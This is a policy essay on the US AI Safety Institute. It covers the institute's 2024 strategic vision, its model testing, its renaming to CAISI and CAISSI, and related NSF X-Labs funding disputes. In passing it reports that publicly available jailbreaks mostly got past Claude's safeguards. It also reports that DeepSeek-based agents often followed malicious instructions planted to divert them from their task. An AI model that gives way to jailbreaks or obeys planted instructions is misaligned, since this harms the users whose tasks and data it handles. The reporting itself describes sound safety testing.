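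Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, which had recommended a similar model, told Zhang, a reporter at the American Institute of Physics, "It's not a true experiment unless there's some way for the thing to fail." NSF can stop a failing lab at the decisions between phases. But when R&D World reported on the initiative, with proposals on quantum systems due on 24 July, NSF had not written the criteria for entering Phase 1. It promised to give them to the teams during Phase 0. Russell warned in his own essay about officials who decide first and find the principle later, which suggests why the timing matters.

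Academics have objected more to where the money might come from. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* (2026) and accused the Trump administration of cutting as much basic research as possible to pay for an experiment. *On overloading notation (and underfunding basic science)* argues that breakthroughs between disciplines depend on basic work within them, which universities do well.

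*NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by up to 30%* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that a memo of 18 June told one unit in NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate that its $260 million budget would fall by 30%. It also reports that the biology directorate lost $200 million. The link between these cuts and X-Labs is less certain, because it rests on the suspicions of unnamed sources who spoke to the journal *Science*.

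Supporters deny the link. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026), by an early champion of independent research organisations, puts X-Labs at about 2% of NSF's research budget and says the money comes from the technology directorate that runs the initiative, not the directorates that fund basic science. The 2% figure seems to be based on NSF spreading the spending evenly, at about $150 million a year. The two cuts that van Deelen reported total about $278 million, so X-Labs is unlikely to account for all of that unless NSF is setting aside several years' money at once.

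## The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 and what became of it

Raimondo released the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, as an international summit on AI opened in Seoul. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, gives the vision's two core principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science.

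The second principle was partly an admission that the institute could not simply apply known tests. The field had no standard metrics for the most advanced models, its methods of testing and validation were underdeveloped, and researchers and governments did little to coordinate their work. Reich later said more bluntly that each company made up its own tests, called them red teaming and put them on its website, so nobody could repeat the tests or compare results between companies.

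The institute set itself three goals:

1. Advance the science of AI safety. This included technical research and tests of advanced models for potential and emerging risks.
2. Articulate, demonstrate and disseminate the practices of AI safety, for example through guidelines on how to evaluate a model and reduce its risks.
3. Support institutions, communities and coordination around AI safety. Raimondo announced the largest project of this kind on the same day, a network of AI safety institutes from several countries.

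The institute's leaders sometimes divided its work differently. Kelly told CSIS that the institute worked on testing, guidance and research. Reich also made testing a separate pillar, and he combined spreading good practice with international coordination. Both gave testing more prominence than the official goals do.

### Does safety lead to innovation?

The strategic vision justifies its first principle with a chain of causes, which Kelly repeated in July 2024: "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." She was answering a question about people who thought safety meant slowing AI down. Allen, her interviewer, agreed, and said by comparison that far fewer people would buy an electric car if it had a 10% chance of bursting into flames. Neither offered any data, although each link is an empirical claim of the kind that Russell's SCORE programme had tried to grade.

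The car comparison makes the link from safety to trust look stronger than it is. Drivers have good reason to care about safety because they are in danger if their car catches fire. But if an AI model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had nothing to do with buying the model, so customers have little reason to pay for protection against this. Trust can also grow without safety. Reich feared this would happen if the public mistook a narrow government test for a general seal of approval.

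People don't always need to trust a system before they adopt it either. ChatGPT was less than two years old when Kelly spoke, and Allen mentioned a world-class programmer who had not found AI systems especially useful but within a year was using them all day. The systems had become better at the job. Trust probably matters more to organisations that have to answer for a supplier's mistakes. Allen suggested that a bank's chief technology officer could take the institute's guidance to a company such as Google or Microsoft and ask whether the company was following it.

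The link from adoption to innovation is the most plausible, since customers bring developers money and show them where their products fail. It is awkward for a safety institute, though, because if the whole chain works, making AI safer also speeds up the development that safety research is struggling to keep up with. Kelly named the fast pace of AI development as the first obstacle to getting safety practices adopted, and said the world spent far less on safety than on development.

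Even if every step works, safety may have only a small effect on innovation. To use invented figures, if each step passed on half of an improvement, a 10% gain in safety would raise trust by 5%, adoption by 2.5% and innovation by 1.25%. If any step passed on nothing, the gain in safety would have no effect on innovation.

Kelly had made a better argument earlier in the same conversation, when she said that if something went wrong with AI, it could be one of the biggest blockers to innovation. This argument requires only that a disaster would frighten the public or provoke heavy regulation, not that customers notice when a product is safe. It also better justifies what the institute did in practice, which was mostly to test for rare but very serious dangers.

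### How much of it was Russell's

Raimondo issued the document unsigned, and her announcement does not say who wrote it. The evidence that Russell was its main author comes from people close to him. His USC Information Sciences Institute biography says he was responsible for developing it, and Tethics & Chill, advertising a talk by Russell and Reich, said his idea of "H > AI" had guided the work. This is Russell's slogan for making sure humans are greater than AI, greater because of it and greater with it. The organisers probably got their description from Russell or his biography, so it adds little independent support.

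The claim is still believable, because Commerce had made shaping the vision part of Russell's job. But the institute already had an agenda when he joined. Commerce had promised standards, testing and research in November 2023, and Kelly and Tabassi had been in their jobs since February. His post was announced only five weeks before the vision's release, so he more likely organised and explained that agenda than chose it.

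Parts of the vision resemble Russell's earlier ideas. The institute planned to assess AI at several levels, from a model's capabilities to its effects on society, and Titus and Russell had argued for much the same thing, which they called violet teaming. It also planned a portfolio of short-term and longer-term research projects, an approach that would have been familiar to anyone who had worked at an ARPA.

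None of this proves authorship. NIST had already treated AI risk as sociotechnical in its AI Risk Management Framework, so that part could just as easily have come from Tabassi, who led the framework's development. Many research organisations also divide their work into projects with different time horizons. Drafts of the document, or an account by a colleague who worked on it, would be much better evidence than these resemblances.

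### Little on record from Russell in office

Communicating the vision to outsiders was part of Russell's job, but very little of what he said about it between April 2024 and January 2025 is on record. Kelly presented it at CSIS. When the institute's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations first met in person in December, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) quoted NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Russell may have spoken in September, when academics and civil society groups met the institute's leaders and staff under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not identify the speaker.

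Russell had a regular public platform, but he used it for his other employer. On the USC Information Sciences Institute's *ISI/nsiders Podcast* (2024), launched that November, he interviewed USC computer scientists about cybersecurity, quantum computing and space. USC introduced him as its AI director. He may well have communicated for the AI Safety Institute mostly in private meetings, which would leave few traces.

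### What the institute had done by January 2025

The institute made its clearest progress on testing. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The two institutes published reports on both models. In one test, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. The American testers also tried publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) on Claude, and most worked. The institutes tested the models before release but published the results some weeks after it, so the reports could inform the public's trust in a model but came too late to inform people's first decision to use it.

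Biden gave the institute more of this work in a national security memorandum of October 2024. Locascio (2024) described the new duties to NIST's advisers in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*. The institute was to be the government's main point of contact with companies for testing frontier models, and had 180 days to test at least two of these models before their release. It also had to develop or recommend benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and coordinate with other agencies on classified tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 180 days ran until April 2025, three months into the next administration. MeriTalk reported that in November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce in which agencies would share expertise, develop new tests and do joint red teaming.

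The institute's main guidance document was a draft on preventing the misuse of advanced models, published in July 2024 with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. In it, the institute asked developers to publish more about their tests and safeguards and to give outsiders a way to report problems. Kelly expected to finish it that year, but the institute issued a second draft in January 2025. Locascio counted the guidance among five products that NIST had delivered under Biden's executive order. Another was software for testing how models respond to attacks. The institute shared credit for the five products with NIST's separate AI Innovation Lab.

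The third goal led to a good deal of activity. The consortium grew to more than 290 members, who worked on subjects such as synthetic content and red teaming. At the December meeting they presented a template for organisations to report how they manage the risks of generative AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members and the United States as its first chair. According to NIST, the members agreed to work together on research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and wider participation around the world.

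China was not a member of the network. Reich, speaking for himself, said there were good arguments both for a network of democracies and for one open to any government that wanted to do the science. Democracies would find it easier to agree on values. But a dangerous model could come from a country outside the network, and Reich wanted at least some public scientific bodies that were not instruments of geopolitics.

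### The missing social half

Participants in the September meeting thought the institute had not yet explained how it would carry out its mission. They accepted that threats to national security and cybersecurity could be far-reaching, but wanted the institute to work on existing harms too, such as biased language models and failures of AI in water systems. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises their advice.

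One participant argued that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and so is not a property of the model itself. The group therefore recommended testing both the model and the setting in which people use it, with help from anthropologists and other social scientists. For example, someone fluent in a less widely used language may notice that a model misses a nuance in it, and that this gap makes the model easier to jailbreak.

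This was close to what Titus and Russell had argued a year earlier, and the institute already had an anthropologist in charge of its vision. It also fit the plan to assess effects on society, though the participants evidently did not think the work yet matched that plan. NIST had a programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, that looked at how people use AI as well as at the models, but Locascio's presentation listed it under the AI Innovation Lab.

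Participants also thought that the institute's tests were limited because developers revealed little about how they built and trained their models. They wanted to know, too, whether a company had changed its next model because of a test. Without that information, outsiders could not tell from the number of tests whether the institute's testing made AI safer.

The narrow focus had political advantages, however. Reich thought the Trump administration had as much reason as Biden's to want to know whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon. He traced the emphasis to the years before the institute existed, when people worried about human extinction began talking to officials about "catastrophic risk" and showing them demonstrations of biological dangers. Officials who had little interest in thought experiments paid attention to the demonstrations. A broader programme might have followed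 the strategic vision more closely, but it might also have been easier for a new administration to abolish.

### A new name and new priorities in June 2025

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that the centre would support American innovation while protecting national security. As a description of the old institute this was unfair, since it had never had the power to regulate anyone. But much of its work survived under the new name:

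| Goal in May 2024 | Closest tasks in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Advance the science of AI safety | Test for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons; compare American AI with that of adversaries; look for backdoors in foreign systems |
| Spread the practices of AI safety | Write guidelines on the security of AI systems; help industry develop voluntary standards |
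| Support institutions and coordination | Work with other federal agencies; oppose foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome; seek American dominance of international standards |

The first two rows show a change of emphasis, but the third is closer to a reversal. The institute had wanted countries to agree on how to test AI, partly so that companies would not face different tests in each market. Its successor was to represent American interests against other governments' rules.

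There is a reasonable case for the new direction. A small agency can't test for everything, and it makes sense to begin with dangers that it can demonstrate and that private companies lack the classified knowledge to assess. American businesses were also adopting Chinese models they knew little about. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. That finding is useful to a company deciding whether to give such an agent access to its email.

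The case against it is that the centre now has to both promote an industry and judge its products. An accurate comparison with DeepSeek may not show whether the American models are safe enough. The emphasis on demonstrable risks also favours dangers that can already be tested for, while much of the original plan was about finding ways to measure the others. The harms to ordinary users that worried people at the September meeting have no obvious place in the new list.

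### "Super intelligence"

The second renaming, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was part of a wider change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and agencies began replacing the term "artificial intelligence". NASA retitled a 2024 introduction to AI, now called *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), and added a note about the order. Within days Trump also announced an "AI czar" for a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Chen, 2026, *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

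The administration presents all this as a race. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* argues that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and get the economic and security rewards. Raimondo had also wanted the United States and its allies to write the rules for AI, but the reason she gave was that their societies uphold "human rights, safety, and trust".

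In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond made a more careful case for the term on behalf of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. "Artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to spam filters. Hammond uses "super intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects and may soon do so in every kind of thinking. This definition would suit CAISSI quite well, since Kelly said in 2024 that the institute was interested in the most capable models, not older kinds of machine learning.

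But the government uses "super intelligence" more broadly than Hammond does. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that it has replaced "artificial intelligence" with the new term generally, and that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Applying it to spam filters as well as to systems that fit Hammond's definition makes it harder to say which systems need testing.

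The change of name at NIST seems to have outpaced any change in the work. The agency retitled its general AI page the day after the order. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) now describes the agency's efforts as research and development, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and putting best practices to use. Locascio's October 2024 presentation listed the same four activities and a fifth, engaging with outside groups and communities.

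CAISSI's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift also continues the original agenda. Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. To use invented figures again, if 30% of volunteers with a model complete a laboratory task and 20% of those without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Better ways to measure this would serve the first goal of 2024, whatever the work is called. Such a study also observes people using a model, so it is closer to violet teaming than a test that only puts questions to the model, but it does not cover how institutions would respond or who would benefit.
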